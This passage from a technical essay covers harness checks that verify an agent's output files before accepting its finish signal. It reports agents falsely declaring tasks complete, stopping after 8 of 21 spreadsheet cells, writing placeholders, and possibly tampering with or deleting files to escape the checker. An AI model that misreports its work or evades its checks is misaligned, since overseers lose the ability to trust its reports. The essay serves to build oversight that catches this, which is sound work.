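**Relative paths.** The name `report.md` doesn't include a directory, so the check needs a rule for where to look. *PlanCompiler* resolves relative paths from the run's folder. For a closure check, the equivalent is the folder where the harness started the agent. The shell's current folder is a poor choice because it changes whenever the agent changes directory. An agent on the orders task might reasonably save the summary as `/out/report.md`, next to the other outputs. If the check finds the file there, its message should give both that location and the expected one, because "report.md is missing" would confuse an agent that has just written the file.

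When a bare name such as `orders.csv` matches the end of exactly one full path in the task, the harness should treat both as the same file, so that it no longer wrongly requires `/app/orders.csv`.

Upper and lower case in file names can also matter. *PlanCompiler* leaves case matching to the file system, so the same check may accept `Report.md` on one machine and reject it on another. A harness on a Mac can pass a file that a grader on Linux will not find.

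**Wildcards and groups of files.** The simple pattern returns nothing for `/out/*.csv` because it does not allow asterisks. *Boutiques* treats a wildcard as a list and saves every file that matches. For a closure check, requiring at least one match is a safe minimum, but it can be far too weak. In *EvoClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents learn from their own runs, one grader looks for an Excel workbook for each of five regions and another for a JSON file for each of five repositories. A test for one match would accept a run that stopped after the first region. When the requirement is "one workbook per region", the number of files depends on the data, so the check has to read the regions from the input and build the five expected names, or at least count the workbooks.

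If a task says to put charts in a folder such as `/out/plots/`, the check should require at least one file in the folder that is new or changed since the run began. The folder's existence is weak evidence that the agent made the charts, because the folder may have been there from the start, or the agent may have created it and stopped before saving anything in it.

**Unnamed outputs.** "Prepare a short summary for the sales team" requires a file but doesn't name it. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of vaguely worded business requests, handles this after the run with an extractor, which searches for the agent's output files and converts them to the form the evaluator expects. The extractor reports "success", "partial" or "failed", along with the files it found. Its instructions forbid it to complete unfinished work, so it should report "partial" if the agent's output is incomplete.

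A closure check can reuse the search by listing the files that are new or changed since the start and using a model to judge whether any of them is the summary. Or the harness can ask the agent where it saved the summary and check that path. Mingbird has a related check that compares the agent's closing summary with the files on disk. This can catch a claim about a file that does not exist, but not an output that the agent forgot to mention.

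### When the list comes out empty

The check should report an empty list separately from a pass. The rule from the first section accepts any finish when the list is empty, so a log that records only "accepted" would hide the failure. On Quesma's sample task, the simple pattern would produce an empty list, and the agent could finish without compiling anything.

The list may be empty because the task requires no files, as when the user asks a question that the agent should answer in its reply or requests a change to a database. When the pattern finds nothing, the harness should have a model read the task. Words such as "write", "save", "create" or "produce" suggest that the pattern missed something. If the model also finds no required files, the harness can show the agent the task text once more, then should accept the finish and record that it checked nothing. Refusing the finish would give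 the agent nothing specific to fix, and the run would continue until it hit a limit.

zhjai's tool also accepts an empty manifest. A fresh installation is deliberately permissive, and the user has to add checks before it can catch anything. But once a person has listed the parts of a project that users can see, the tool refuses completion if the agent changed one of those parts and no check covers it. This suits a team that reviews code, because someone can add the missing check. In an unattended run nobody can, and the agent would be stuck.

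A partial list of required files is more dangerous than an empty one because there is no warning that anything is missing. If the harness lists `/out/clean.csv` but misses `report.md`, it logs a successful check of one file.

### How extraction errors add up

A harness can find most required files and still produce many incomplete lists. Suppose a task has five required files and the harness finds each with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that it finds all five is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.77, so nearly a quarter of the lists would lack at least one file. With ten required files, the probability falls to about 0.60. To get complete lists for 95% of five-file tasks, the harness would have to find each file with a probability of about 0.99.

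Real errors are seldom independent. A pattern that omits `.xlsx` misses all five regional workbooks together. If each file has a 0.95 chance of being found, the probability of a complete list ranges from 0.75, when no task misses more than one file, to 0.95, when the five files are always missed together.

The harness can also list files that the task does not require. If the text mentions five other files, such as inputs and examples, and the harness leaves out each one with probability 0.95, the chance of an exactly correct list is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, again about 0.60.

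An extra entry in the list usually does more harm than a missing one. Suppose the agent forgets `report.md` in 4% of runs and the list omits it in 5%. The missing entry matters only when both errors occur in the same run, which happens in 0.2% of runs if the errors are independent. But if the list wrongly includes `/app/orders.csv`, the check blocks every run of the task, even when the agent has done everything right.

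The 0.2% is optimistic, because wording that the harness misreads may also mislead the agent. Both can easily miss an output mentioned only in passing, especially if the same model does the work and draws up the list. Even so, the difference in consequences suggests treating doubtful entries more leniently. If a contract or an unambiguous instruction names the file, the check can require it. If the harness has only inferred that the file is needed, it should remind the agent about the file and let it finish.

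### Two guards that read the task

Two research projects have produced harnesses that use the task text in this way. In both, a model wrote the guard through "harness evolution", in which a model studies an agent's past runs, rewrites parts of the harness and tests the new version, without changing the agent's own model.

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) examined 16 harnesses that had evolved in this way. One began as MiniSWE, a simple coding agent, and evolved on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Its 18th generation contains a guard that looks for visible test files in the workspace and derives hints from the task about what the agent should deliver. During the run, the guard also records whether the agent has inspected the tests and whether any failed check remains unresolved.

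When the agent tries to submit, the guard can replace the finish signal with a warning. It has warnings for five problems:

- test files that the agent has not inspected
- software packages in a broken state
- failed checks that the agent has not resolved
- missing files
- violations of the "deliverable boundary", the limits that the guard has inferred from the task

The guard computes a fingerprint for each warning and gives that warning only once. If the agent repeats the same submission, it can go through. Wang and colleagues point out that the guard is therefore not an unconditional veto.

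This limits the harm from extraction errors. If such a guard wrongly demanded `/out/dropped.csv` in the orders task, the agent could submit again and finish after one extra step. But an agent could ignore a correct warning about `report.md` in the same way. The once-only rule therefore suits a list built from hints better than one taken from a contract. The evolved agent passed more attempts than the original, but it also contained other changes, including new instructions about exact output paths and formats.

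Another evolved version of MiniSWE uses the task text only to produce reminders. Its code searches that text for wording associated with exhaustive outputs or with evidence that the agent could easily damage, and adds matching guidance to the prompt. A false match only adds unnecessary text, because the code never blocks the agent from finishing.

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ModularRSI*, describe a guard that reads acceptance conditions from the task. It came from a task to build FFmpeg, a program for converting video, which the agent failed in all three attempts. The task required `ldd`, a command that lists the shared libraries a program loads, to show libavcodec, libavformat and libx264. In the attempt the paper describes in detail, the program could convert and inspect a video, but `ldd` showed only libx264 of the three, because the agent had built the other two as static archives,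 whose code becomes part of the program itself. The agent declared the task complete twice in a row without running another command. The build passed nine of the grader's tests and failed one.

A check for the FFmpeg program file would have accepted this build. The simple pattern would not have helped either, because the three library names have no file extension. The task explicitly stated the missing requirement, which was a condition on the program.

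The model rewriting the harness responded by adding `completion_integrity_guard`, which reads the acceptance checklist from the task. If the agent declares completion without running a command, the guard shows the checklist again and prompts the agent to run the checks. The guard does not run `ldd` itself, so it doesn't need to turn the English conditions into code. The agent still has to choose suitable checks and report the results honestly. A completion message that includes an unrelated command would not trigger the guard.

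In a later round, all three attempts at the FFmpeg task passed. In one, the harness repeated the checklist, and the agent wrote and ran a verification script that included `ldd`. The output listed all three libraries, and all ten tests passed. Wu and colleagues caution that the harness had changed in other ways by then, so they cannot credit the improvement to the guard alone.

A later version, `planning_with_guard`, also keeps the task's requirements in view while the agent works. It arose partly from a task to move a sales pipeline from the language Scala to PySpark, a Python tool for large datasets. The instructions were to exclude rows with no product category, but the old code kept them. In one attempt, the agent followed the instructions and produced 47 rows. In another, it followed the old code, produced 52 and failed. Both attempts produced an output file, so a list of required files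 could not have distinguished the two. When the task came up again under the new version, the guard prompted one agent to check again before it finished. The agent noticed the conflict, followed the written requirement and passed.

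## Testing whether each required file is acceptable

Code needs little computation to check that a required file exists, is new and opens in its format. Testing whether the file answers the task is harder, and usually takes a model when the file is a written summary. The harness should run the tests that need the least computation first, since a model can't judge a missing file. The table lists seven tests in that order, each of which catches the defect that the one before it misses. It applies them to `/out/clean.csv`, the cleaned copy of `/data/orders.csv` in the orders task.

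| Test | Condition | Defect it catches | Defect it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | Something is at the path | The agent never wrote the file | A folder with the file's name |
| Regular file | The path leads to a file, not a folder | A folder with the file's name | A file of zero bytes |
| Not empty | At least one byte is not whitespace | A file of zero bytes | An old file from before the run |
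| Changed | Nothing was at the path at the start, or the hash now differs | An old file from before the run | An Excel workbook saved under a `.csv` name |
| Parses | A parser for the format reads the whole file without an error | An Excel workbook saved under a `.csv` name | A header with no rows |
| Structure | The expected columns are there, all rows have the same number of fields, and there is at least one row of data | A header with no rows | Rows lost during cleaning |
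| Content | The values agree with what code can recompute from the input, or a model judges that they answer the task | Rows lost during cleaning | A valid order that the agent dropped by mistake |

Lu, McAuley and Zhang (2026), in *Pack Light, CarryOn*, use many of these tests for another purpose. Their system, CarryOn, shortens an agent's conversation by replacing old messages with records of finished work, so it needs evidence that the work is really in the workspace. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop tasks, its code can check the following without changing anything:

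- whether the file exists at the expected path
- whether its hash differs from the one recorded at the start
- whether it is empty
- whether a Word, PowerPoint or Excel file has a valid internal structure
- how a document's text has changed, and whether it contains placeholder-like text
- whether a phrase copied from the task is present

Lu and colleagues describe these checks as consistency safeguards. CarryOn does not use them to decide when an agent may finish, but a closure check could use all six.

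### Existence, type and size

An agent can mistakenly create a folder named `clean.csv` instead of a file. If it uses PySpark to save a table to `/out/clean.csv`, PySpark creates a folder with that name and puts the data in separate files inside it. An existence test accepts the folder, but a program that expects a single CSV file can't open it.

Some published checks deliberately accept folders. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a model generates command-line tasks and uses a fixed library of functions to write the hidden checks that grade them. One of these functions, `expect_file`, passes if the path holds "a non-empty file or a directory". This is convenient when some tasks ask for folders, but it would also accept the PySpark folder. A closure check should record whether the task requires a file or a folder.

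Zero-byte files often come from crashes. With the command `python clean.py > /out/clean.csv`, the shell creates the output file before Python starts. If the script then fails immediately, the empty file stays on disk.

A test of file size alone would accept a `report.md` that contains only a few blank lines. Removing whitespace before testing for emptiness fixes this for text files but not for Office formats. A blank Excel workbook is several kilobytes because it is a compressed archive of other files, so the check has to open the workbook and look for cells with data.

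An agent may write a required file to the wrong directory. For example, if the user asks for `/out/clean.csv` and an agent working in `/app` writes to `out/clean.csv`, without the leading slash, it creates `/app/out/clean.csv` instead. The existence test should fail, and its message should give the location of any new file with the same name so that the agent can move the file instead of repeating the work.

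`report.md` is different because the task names no folder. *Veritas* (2026) has a model write a program to verify each task, and forbids the model to require a path or format that the task doesn't specify. If the agent saved the summary as `/out/report.md`, a closure check that expected it in the starting folder should return "cannot tell" rather than "fail".

### Whether the file has changed

Suppose `/out/clean.csv` was already there when the run began, left over from last month's orders. It is a regular file with data and the right columns. Without a record of the starting workspace, the check could easily accept it.

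Comparing hashes is more reliable than comparing modification times, because a hash depends only on a file's contents. The command `touch` gives an old file a new time without changing its contents, and unpacking an archive can give a new file an old time.

However, an unchanged hash does not prove that the agent did nothing, because an agent that redid the work could produce the same bytes if the old file was already correct. The check should therefore return "cannot tell" for an unchanged output, unless the task explicitly asked for a change. The harness could avoid the problem by moving old outputs elsewhere before the run, but the agent might need them, for instance to match last month's layout.

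A changed hash is also weak evidence because it shows only that the file changed, even if the change was one added blank line.

The harness can also run its tests once before the agent starts. A test that already passes at that point gives no evidence that the agent did the work. In the orders task, a pass on `/out/clean.csv` before the run would reveal the leftover file. Huang and colleagues split their tasks into segments and ran each segment's generated checks on the workspace as it stood before that segment's work. The checks correctly reported a failure in 601 of 602 segments.

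Test results can also be out of date, because an agent may test a good file and then damage it with a last edit. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) sets a suitable standard for evidence: a check must examine the real final artefact, and a stale log or copied output does not count. A closure check should read the file again at each finish signal, even if it passed earlier in the run.

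### Format and structure

How much parsing reveals about a file depends on the format. JSON has strict rules, so a parser rejects a file that breaks off halfway. CSV rules are so loose that the sentence "The cleaned orders are attached." is a valid file with one column, and so is a typical error message. Almost any text is valid Markdown, so parsing `report.md` reveals almost nothing.

Specialised formats allow much stronger tests. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional engineering work, uses a separate parser for each kind of file, such as technical drawings, building models and simulation results. This lets it test properties of the design itself, such as whether a hole goes all the way through a part. One such test allows up to 0.1 cubic millimetres of leftover material.

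For `clean.csv`, the structure test catches most of the faults that parsing misses. A filter that matches nothing, for example because it compares the text "2026" with the number 2026, often produces a header with no rows. The script still finishes without an error and writes a valid file. The check should count data rows with a CSV parser rather than count lines, since a quoted field can contain a line break. It should accept zero rows only if `orders.csv` also has none.

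The orders task does not list the columns of `clean.csv`. A cleaned copy should probably have the same columns as the input, but an agent could reasonably rename `Order ID` to `order_id` while cleaning. A test for identical headers would block that run.

The library by Huang and colleagues allows for such variation when it reads tables. It ignores case in column names and treats hyphens, underscores and spaces alike. It accepts commas, tabs or vertical bars between columns, and it can read a table without a header. This tolerance is safe in their pipeline because the same functions also grade the files. A closure check has no control over the grader, so it could accept `Order ID` in a file where the grader requires `order_id`. It should therefore require an exact match for any name the task gives and allow variation elsewhere.

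*Aion* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives forecasting agents a longer list of structural checks, including the required columns, the number and order of rows, date alignment, missing predictions, duplicate rows and values of an impossible size. In the paper's example, adapted from a competition to forecast shop sales, the output needs 2,640 rows, one for each combination of day, store and product family. A check can calculate that number from the task's data.

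The same example shows that files with a valid structure can differ widely in quality. Two agents built on the same model each submitted a forecast that the scoring server accepted, but their errors on the competition's measure were 1.68 and 0.44 (lower is better).

### Content

For data files, code can often test the content without knowing the right answer. *Veritas* tells its model not to invent a reference answer and, for scientific quantities, to prefer properties it can recompute from the task's own data, such as conserved quantities. In the orders task, the number of rows should be conserved, so the rows in `clean.csv` and `dropped.csv` should add up to the rows in `orders.csv`. If `orders.csv` has 1,000 rows and `clean.csv` has 960, `dropped.csv` should list 40. If a faulty step in the cleaning script lost another 25 rows without recording them, `clean.csv` would have 935 rows and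 the total would be only 975.

The total can also be correct when the agent has cleaned the data wrongly. For example, an agent that drops 40 valid orders still passes if it lists them all in `dropped.csv`. Zhang and colleagues warn their reviewing model about this kind of "proxy", a weaker check that a wrong answer could also pass. They also warn it about a "shared mistake", where the reviewer repeats the agent's error. A closure check has the same weakness if it takes its cleaning rule from the agent's script.

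When the output is software, the best way to test its content is often to use it. In one task by Huang and colleagues, the agent must make a plug-in loadable by the installed version of `pppd`, a program for network connections. The agent can successfully copy the plug-in into the folder for that version, and `expect_file` confirms that it is there. But `pppd` looks for plug-ins in its own folder, so the copy is weak evidence that the plug-in will load. A second check starts `pppd` with the full path to the plug-in and looks for the line reporting that the plug-in has loaded.

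A third check in that task compares the agent's list of plug-ins with the files on disk. It follows the pipeline's general rule that each check must compute its expected values from the live system and never use numbers the model read while writing the task. A closure check should follow this rule too. If the harness stored the row count of `orders.csv` in its settings, the check would fail as soon as someone used the task with new data.

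**Placeholders.** A `report.md` that contains only "Summary goes here" can pass checks that the file exists, has text, is new and is valid Markdown. Code can search for phrases such as "goes here", "TODO" or "lorem ipsum", but it would miss a file that contains only "This report summarises the cleaned orders", and it would flag a good report that mentions a column named TODO. So a match should make the check return "cannot tell" and call a reviewing model if the harness has one.

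The verification prompt of *OneDayAgent* is an example of such a review. It asks the model three questions:

1. Do the files contain the deliverables that the task requested?
2. Is their content substantive and relevant, and not just placeholders?
3. Do they address the key requirements?

The model must not fail a task because the agent's summary is vague, a file's preview is cut off, or the formatting differs slightly from the request. These rules prevent some unfair failures. For example, a long file can look incomplete when the preview shows only its beginning.

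For some files the model receives only a name and a size, and one rule in the prompt is to assume that such a file has content. This rule is too generous, because a blank Excel workbook could pass. A closure check should return "cannot tell" for a file whose contents the model did not receive.

The prompt tells the model to judge by the files, but it still includes the agent's summary. Advani's judges rated runs as more complete when the transcript contained confident language, so it would be safer to remove the summary. *Aion* goes further by giving its final reviewer as little context as possible. The reviewer rereads the task and the files on disk, and may not rely on the coordinating agent's account of what happened.

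*OneDayAgent*'s results suggest that its review is lenient. In a run on 104 everyday tasks with the model GLM-5.2, 95 deliverables passed verification at the first attempt, but only 58 of the 104 tasks earned a perfect score from the benchmark's judge. The review therefore accepted at least 37 deliverables that the judge marked down.

The other nine went to a repair stage, which recovered six. In the case the paper describes in detail, the agent had to edit a presentation about the language of flowers. The editing step crashed, and the reviewing model detected that the presentation was missing. The agent then produced it and passed. A test for a new or changed presentation file would have detected this without a model.

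### When an empty file is correct

If the cleaning drops no rows, it is acceptable for the agent to write `/out/dropped.csv` with only a header, leave it as a zero-byte file, or not write it at all. A rule that every output must be non-empty would block the second and third options, and the agent might then add a meaningless row just to finish. `expect_file` has the same problem, since it fails any zero-byte file.

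The fix is to replace the non-empty rule with an expected number of rows, which is the number in `orders.csv` minus the number in `clean.csv`. If the expected number is 0, all three outcomes above pass. If it is 40 and `dropped.csv` is missing or has no data, the test fails. If it is 40 and the file lists 38, the test should return "cannot tell", because the agent may have merged two pairs of duplicate orders and not counted them as dropped. The comparison functions by Huang and colleagues make a similar exception for empty sets. They normally treat an empty expected value as a failure, because a check can otherwise pass when there is nothing to test, but they count two empty sets as equal.

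This rule makes the test of one file depend on another. If `clean.csv` is missing, the check can't calculate how many rows `dropped.csv` should have. *EngiWorld* fails every criterion that depends on a missing file, which makes sense for a grader that awards points. A closure check that did the same would report a problem with `dropped.csv` even if that file is fine. It is more accurate for the check to report "cannot tell" for `dropped.csv`, and the agent still has to supply `clean.csv`.

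### Pass, fail or cannot tell

Several published systems have a third result besides pass and fail, but its meaning varies. CarryOn marks each condition as supported, contradicted or unknown. If a file has several conditions, the overall result is "contradicted" if any condition is contradicted, and otherwise "unknown" if any is unknown. *Anchor* (2026) uses PASS, FAIL and NA, where NA means that a rule does not apply, such as an invoice rule in a task with no invoice policy. An unneeded `dropped.csv` is also a case of NA, and a closure check can count it as a pass.

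A closure check also needs a rule for errors in the test itself. Huang and colleagues' pipeline counts a check script that stops before its last line as a failure. Zhang and colleagues instruct their reviewer to report a requirement as unverified if the decisive check cannot run, because "a check that didn't run proves nothing". The second rule suits a closure check better, because an agent cannot repair a missing parser or a bug in the harness.

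The function below tests one file and returns a result with a reason. `start_hash` holds the hashes from before the run.

```python
def test_file(item, start_hash):
    p = item.path
    try:
        if exists(p) and not is_regular_file(p):
            return FAIL, f"{p} is not a regular file"

        if not exists(p) or read_bytes(p).strip() == b"":
            if item.data_needed == "no":
                return PASS, f"{p} needs no data in this run"
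            if item.data_needed == "unknown":
                return CANNOT_TELL, f"unclear whether {p} needs data"
            if exists(p):
                return FAIL, f"{p} is blank"
            other = find_new_file_with_same_name(p)
            if other and not item.folder_given:
                return CANNOT_TELL, f"expected {p}, found {other}"
            return FAIL, f"{p} is missing; same name found at: {other}"

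        doubt = None
        if sha256(p) == start_hash.get(p):
            doubt = f"{p} has not changed since the run began"

        data = parse(p, item.format)
        for test in item.tests:        # structure first, then content
            result, reason = test(data)
            if result == FAIL:
                return FAIL, reason
            if result == CANNOT_TELL:
                doubt = doubt or reason

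        if doubt:
            return CANNOT_TELL, doubt
        return PASS, f"{p} passed every test"

    except FormatError as e:
        return FAIL, f"{p} does not parse: {e}"
    except Exception as e:
        return CANNOT_TELL, f"the test of {p} did not finish: {e}"
```

For `clean.csv` and `report.md`, `data_needed` is always "yes". For `dropped.csv`, the harness sets `data_needed` just before the test by comparing the two row counts, and uses "unknown" if it cannot read one of the files. `folder_given` is true for the two files in `/out` and false for `report.md`.

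The function follows CarryOn's rule for combining results. It treats an unchanged file as doubtful but still runs the remaining tests, so a leftover `clean.csv` with no rows fails. If the leftover file passes every other test, the function returns "cannot tell", and the harness needs a separate rule to decide whether the agent may finish.

Each call also needs a time limit, because a parser can hang on a damaged file and a content test may start other programs. Huang and colleagues allow 120 seconds for a command and ten minutes for a whole script. If the harness raises an exception at the limit, the last line of the function converts it to "cannot tell".

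## Refusing a finish and sending the agent back to work

Refusing a finish helps only if the agent can act on the harness's message and has enough budget left to do so. Suppose the agent in the orders task writes `/out/clean.csv` and `/out/dropped.csv` but not `report.md`, then signals that it has finished.

### Intercepting the finish signal

The harness can intercept a finish most easily when the agent finishes by calling a tool. The model calls `submit()`, and the harness runs the closure check before returning a result. If every file passes, the run ends. If `report.md` is missing, the harness returns the refusal as the result of the call, as it would return the output of a shell command, and the loop continues.

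A text-only reply is harder to intercept than a call to a finishing tool, but a harness can still run its check after the reply and add the refusal as a new message, as Claude Code's stop hooks do. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), which draws mainly on Joshi's own desktop harness, Crewroom, therefore goes too far in claiming that no check can run at the end of a text-only turn. It contrasts such endings with a finishing tool, which lets the harness first check, for example, whether background commands are still running. After a text-only reply, the user may have read "All three files are ready" before the harness refuses the finish. The agent may also reword its closing message when it finishes again, so the user sees two of them. The harness should withdraw or mark the one it refused.

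The check has to cover every point where the harness can end the run. In Crewroom, the function that runs a turn has 62 exits, counting breaks, continues, returns and exceptions. One design Joshi lists sends every exit through a single function that records why the turn ended. A closure check fits well in that function, where it can refuse a normal finish or, if the run hits a time limit, at least record which files are missing.

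Before testing any files, the harness should confirm that the model's reply is complete. In one of Joshi's tests of Crewroom, which used a scripted stand-in for the model provider, the reply broke off without a finish reason, the field that records why the model stopped. Crewroom showed the partial reply, stored it as complete and exited with code 0, which means success. In a harness that treats any text-only reply as a finish signal, a network fault just before the agent's next tool call could end a run in the same way. If the finish reason is missing, the harness should request the reply again without counting this as a refused finish.

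The check can also give a wrong result if commands are still running in the background. In another of Joshi's tests, Crewroom reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command kept running and completed its work. If such a command is still writing `clean.csv`, the check may read an incomplete file, or pass a file that changes a moment later. The harness should wait for these commands to finish or stop them before it runs the check.

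The function below handles a finish signal, using `test_file` from the previous section.

```python
def on_finish(run, claims_success):
    wait_for_or_stop_background_commands(run)

    failed, unclear = [], []
    for item in run.required:
        result, reason = test_file(item, run.start_hash)
        if result == FAIL:
            failed.append(reason)
        elif result == CANNOT_TELL:
            unclear.append(reason)

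    if not claims_success:
        return end(run, "agent reported failure", failed + unclear)

    can_repair = run.budget_left >= MIN_REPAIR_BUDGET
    if failed and can_repair and run.refusals < MAX_REFUSALS:
        run.refusals += 1
        return send_back(run, failed + unclear)
    if unclear and not failed and can_repair and not run.reminded:
        run.reminded = True
        return send_back(run, unclear)

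    if failed:
        return end(run, "finished with failed files", failed + unclear)
    if unclear:
        return end(run, "finished unverified", unclear)
    return end(run, "passed", [])
```

### What the agent gets back

If the message reads only "task incomplete", the agent has to work out what is missing. It may reread the task and notice `report.md`, but it may also redo the cleaning, or decide that its files are fine and finish again. A more useful message for the same failure would be:

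```text
Finish refused (1 of 3).
Missing: report.md
Expected at: /app/report.md. No new file with this name exists elsewhere.
Required by: "save a summary as report.md"
Next: write the summary to /app/report.md, then finish again.
Passed: /out/clean.csv and /out/dropped.csv. Do not change these.
If you cannot write the file, finish with success=false and explain why.
```

The full path keeps the agent from saving the summary in the wrong folder. The quoted words let the agent compare the requirement with the task, which matters when the harness has listed a file by mistake. The line about files that passed discourages needless edits to finished work. The last line gives the agent an alternative to writing a placeholder if it cannot do the job.

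When a requirement has several parts, the refusal message should include a count. One StructAgent task required the agent to fill in the host city of three machine-learning conferences for each year from 2013 to 2019, a total of 21 spreadsheet cells. Wu and colleagues report that the agent claimed to be done after filling only 8 cells. The harness's auditor refused the claim and accepted a later one only when all 21 cities were present. A test that the spreadsheet existed and contained data would have passed with 8 cells filled. An agent without the auditor left many cells blank, pasted a search query into one, and ran out of steps.

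Even a specific message may not change what the agent does. In *CANDID*, Lee and Choi (2026) study small open models that operate a desktop computer from screenshots. In one method they test, a model acts as a strict verifier whenever the agent declares DONE. If the verifier rejects the claim, the harness replaces DONE with a wait. The next prompt contains the reason, the missing steps and an instruction not to terminate until the missing evidence is visible. Agents built on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B repeated DONE after 73.4% of these rejections. Lee and Choi argue that small models often can't turn criticism into a different action.

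In the CANDID method, when the agent proposes DONE, the harness samples four more actions from the same model for the same screen. It lets the agent finish only if all four are also DONE. Otherwise, it removes DONE and chooses from the remaining actions. With OpenCUA-7B on 361 desktop tasks, this reduced the average number of false successes from 241 to 172. The number of runs that reached the 100-step limit rose from 19 to 65, so some of the agents that CANDID kept working never finished.

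A closure check for files can apply the same lesson with less computation. The check has already identified the missing path, so it can give the agent a concrete next action without sampling one.

### From advice to veto

Harnesses differ in how firmly they hold an agent to the check.

| Force | When the agent tries to finish | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The run ends | The agent ignores the instruction |
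| Single warning | The harness objects once, then accepts | The agent finishes again without a repair |
| Limited refusals | The harness refuses up to a set number of times | A wrong check wastes several attempts |
| Hard veto | The harness refuses until the check passes or the budget runs out | A wrong check uses up the whole budget |

*KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes a general-purpose coding assistant that relies on its system prompt to make the agent verify its work before finishing. The prompt has a section on this verification and, elsewhere, an instruction to run the code-checking tools and fix every error, including errors that were there before. Sen includes old errors because the model might otherwise dismiss them and call `finish` despite a broken build. The agent itself fills in all three arguments of the `finish` tool: a success flag, a flag for continuing in a new session,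 and a summary.

An instruction in the prompt is easy to add, but it only makes the behaviour more likely. Joshi tried to stop a small model from writing its closing message twice. In ten real runs per option, a sentence in the prompt did not reduce the repeated messages, while a rule in the harness eliminated them. Code can check whether a file exists as easily as it can detect a repeated message, so a harness has little reason to rely on the prompt alone.

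*NavHarness* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent one warning. Its agents guide a simulated robot through a house to find objects and places. When an agent tries to stop, it reports whether it has reached the goal. A separate judge model then returns "complete", "incomplete" or "unknown". The judge receives the goal, up to twelve camera frames, the map and the execution records, but not the agent's conversation or self-assessment.

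If the judge's verdict is definite and contradicts the agent's report, the harness returns the evidence to the agent as a warning, and the agent can then continue searching. If the agent asks again to stop, the harness lets it. The agent gets only one warning per task, even if the harness later restarts the search in a fresh conversation. The MiniSWE guard described earlier also gives each warning only once.

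NavHarness compares the judge's verdict with the agent's report, so an agent that reports failure can stop at once if the judge's verdict is also failure. The function above is slightly more lenient and lets any agent that reports failure stop. A stricter harness could first send such an agent back once, in case it gave up too early.

When an agent announces work but makes no tool call, Crewroom refuses the finish and prompts the agent to continue, up to three times. Joshi recommends that every such guard have a stated limit and that the user be able to see the true count.

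StructAgent comes close to a hard veto on finishing. It accepts DONE only after a verification step and a final audit, although an agent can also declare a task impossible. The check can also hold the agent back in the middle of a task. In one example, the agent had to extract an image from a document and set it as the desktop wallpaper. The agent appeared to have exported the image, but the verifier found no matching file and kept that step open until a shell command showed that the image was on disk.

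How firmly the check refuses should depend on how reliable the list of required files and the tests are. The check can refuse several times if a missing file is named in an output contract, but should give only the single reminder recommended earlier if the file was inferred. A hard veto suits work where an incomplete result is worse than none, provided a person can step in when the check is wrong.

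### Whether an uncertain verdict blocks

A closure check sometimes can't determine whether a file is acceptable, for example when `clean.csv` has not changed since the run began. Published systems handle this differently. In NavHarness, an unknown verdict does not block the agent. In StructAgent, an uncertain requirement keeps its previous status, so a pending one stays pending and the planner has to deal with it.

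The strict verifier that Lee and Choi tested refuses a finish when in doubt. Its prompt includes the instruction to "prefer false negatives over false positives", meaning it is better to reject finished work than to accept unfinished work. The harness also rejects a positive verdict if the verifier mentions any uncertainty. The agents completed 34.2% of tasks with the verifier and 35.3% with no check, so the verifier did not help.

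The verifier was also much less strict than its prompt required. It ran on 112 tasks that the agents failed, and it accepted DONE in 95 of them. These counts use each task's final outcome, so they don't show whether each decision was right. Still, telling a model to be strict evidently doesn't make it good at detecting unfinished work.

Refusing doubtful finishes sends more successful agents back to work when the evidence is poor. Wu and colleagues compared two verifiers at the point where an agent declares a task done, using 354 scored runs. A verifier given only screenshots recognised 67% of the runs that had succeeded. With files, command output and other data from the machine, the figure rose to 81%. A harness that refused every finish the screenshot verifier did not accept would have sent a third of the successful agents back to work they had already done.

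For files, a reasonable compromise is to question the file once and then accept the agent's answer. If `clean.csv` is unchanged, the harness can prompt the agent to regenerate it or confirm that it is current. When the agent tries to finish again, the harness accepts and records the run as unverified. This adds one unnecessary step if the file was already current, but it gives the agent a chance to replace a file left over from last month.

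### Whether the file or the checker is at fault

A test can also fail because the checker is broken, and then sending the agent back is useless. *Bounded Loops* points out that this can look identical to a failure caused by the agent. If the harness can't parse a file, the cause may be the agent's bad work or a damaged file that belongs to the checker.

The paper's solution is to check who owns the faulty file. Before the run starts, the harness has a list of files that the agent may not modify, written to prevent tampering. If the agent may write the faulty file, the work is wrong and the agent should fix it. If the file is protected, the checker is broken and the agent cannot fix it. There are therefore three possible verdicts: the work passes, the work is wrong, or the checker is broken. The harness can reach a verdict without consulting the agent, its transcript or the history of the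 run.

Suppose the harness for the orders task keeps the expected column names in its own file, `columns.json`. If `clean.csv` doesn't parse, the harness refuses the finish, but if `columns.json` doesn't parse, it should alert its operator. The harness also refuses if `clean.csv` is missing, because *Bounded Loops* treats "there was nothing to check" as a statement about the work. Otherwise an agent could escape the check by deleting the file.

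The rule works only if the agent cannot tamper with the checker. If the check runs inside the agent's own environment, the agent may have removed the parser or changed its settings, so a fault in the checker could be the agent's doing. Running the check outside that environment makes it clear who is responsible for a fault.

The `test_file` function returns "cannot tell" for any unexpected error, so it doesn't distinguish doubts about the work from faults in the checker. A harness that applies the ownership rule would separate them, since the agent can respond only to doubts about its work. If the checker is broken, the harness can accept the finish and record that the files are unverified. Where mistakes would have serious consequences, it should pause and ask a person.

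A broken checker can end many runs. *EVOCOWORK* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested harnesses that a model had revised on tasks that require documents, spreadsheets and presentations. One revision added code that looked for the completion signal in the model's reply after a formatting error. The code called `split`, which works on text, but some replies arrived as a list of blocks, and the resulting error ended 31 of 120 runs.

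In one of those runs, the agent had to update shipping and tax information across five files. It stopped after four model calls and saved nothing, while the original harness produced all five files. The runs that crashed averaged 6.0 out of 100, and the others averaged 48.8. On the tasks without a crash, the original harness scored 42.3, so the revised one might have been better overall without the bug. Liu and colleagues treat this comparison only as a diagnostic, because they defined the groups after seeing the failures.

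The error handling in `test_file` would not have prevented this crash, because the fault was in the code that read the model's reply. All code that runs at the finish signal needs error handling, including the code that builds the file list and writes the refusal. Developers should also test this code with empty replies, lists and truncated text.

### How many refusals to allow

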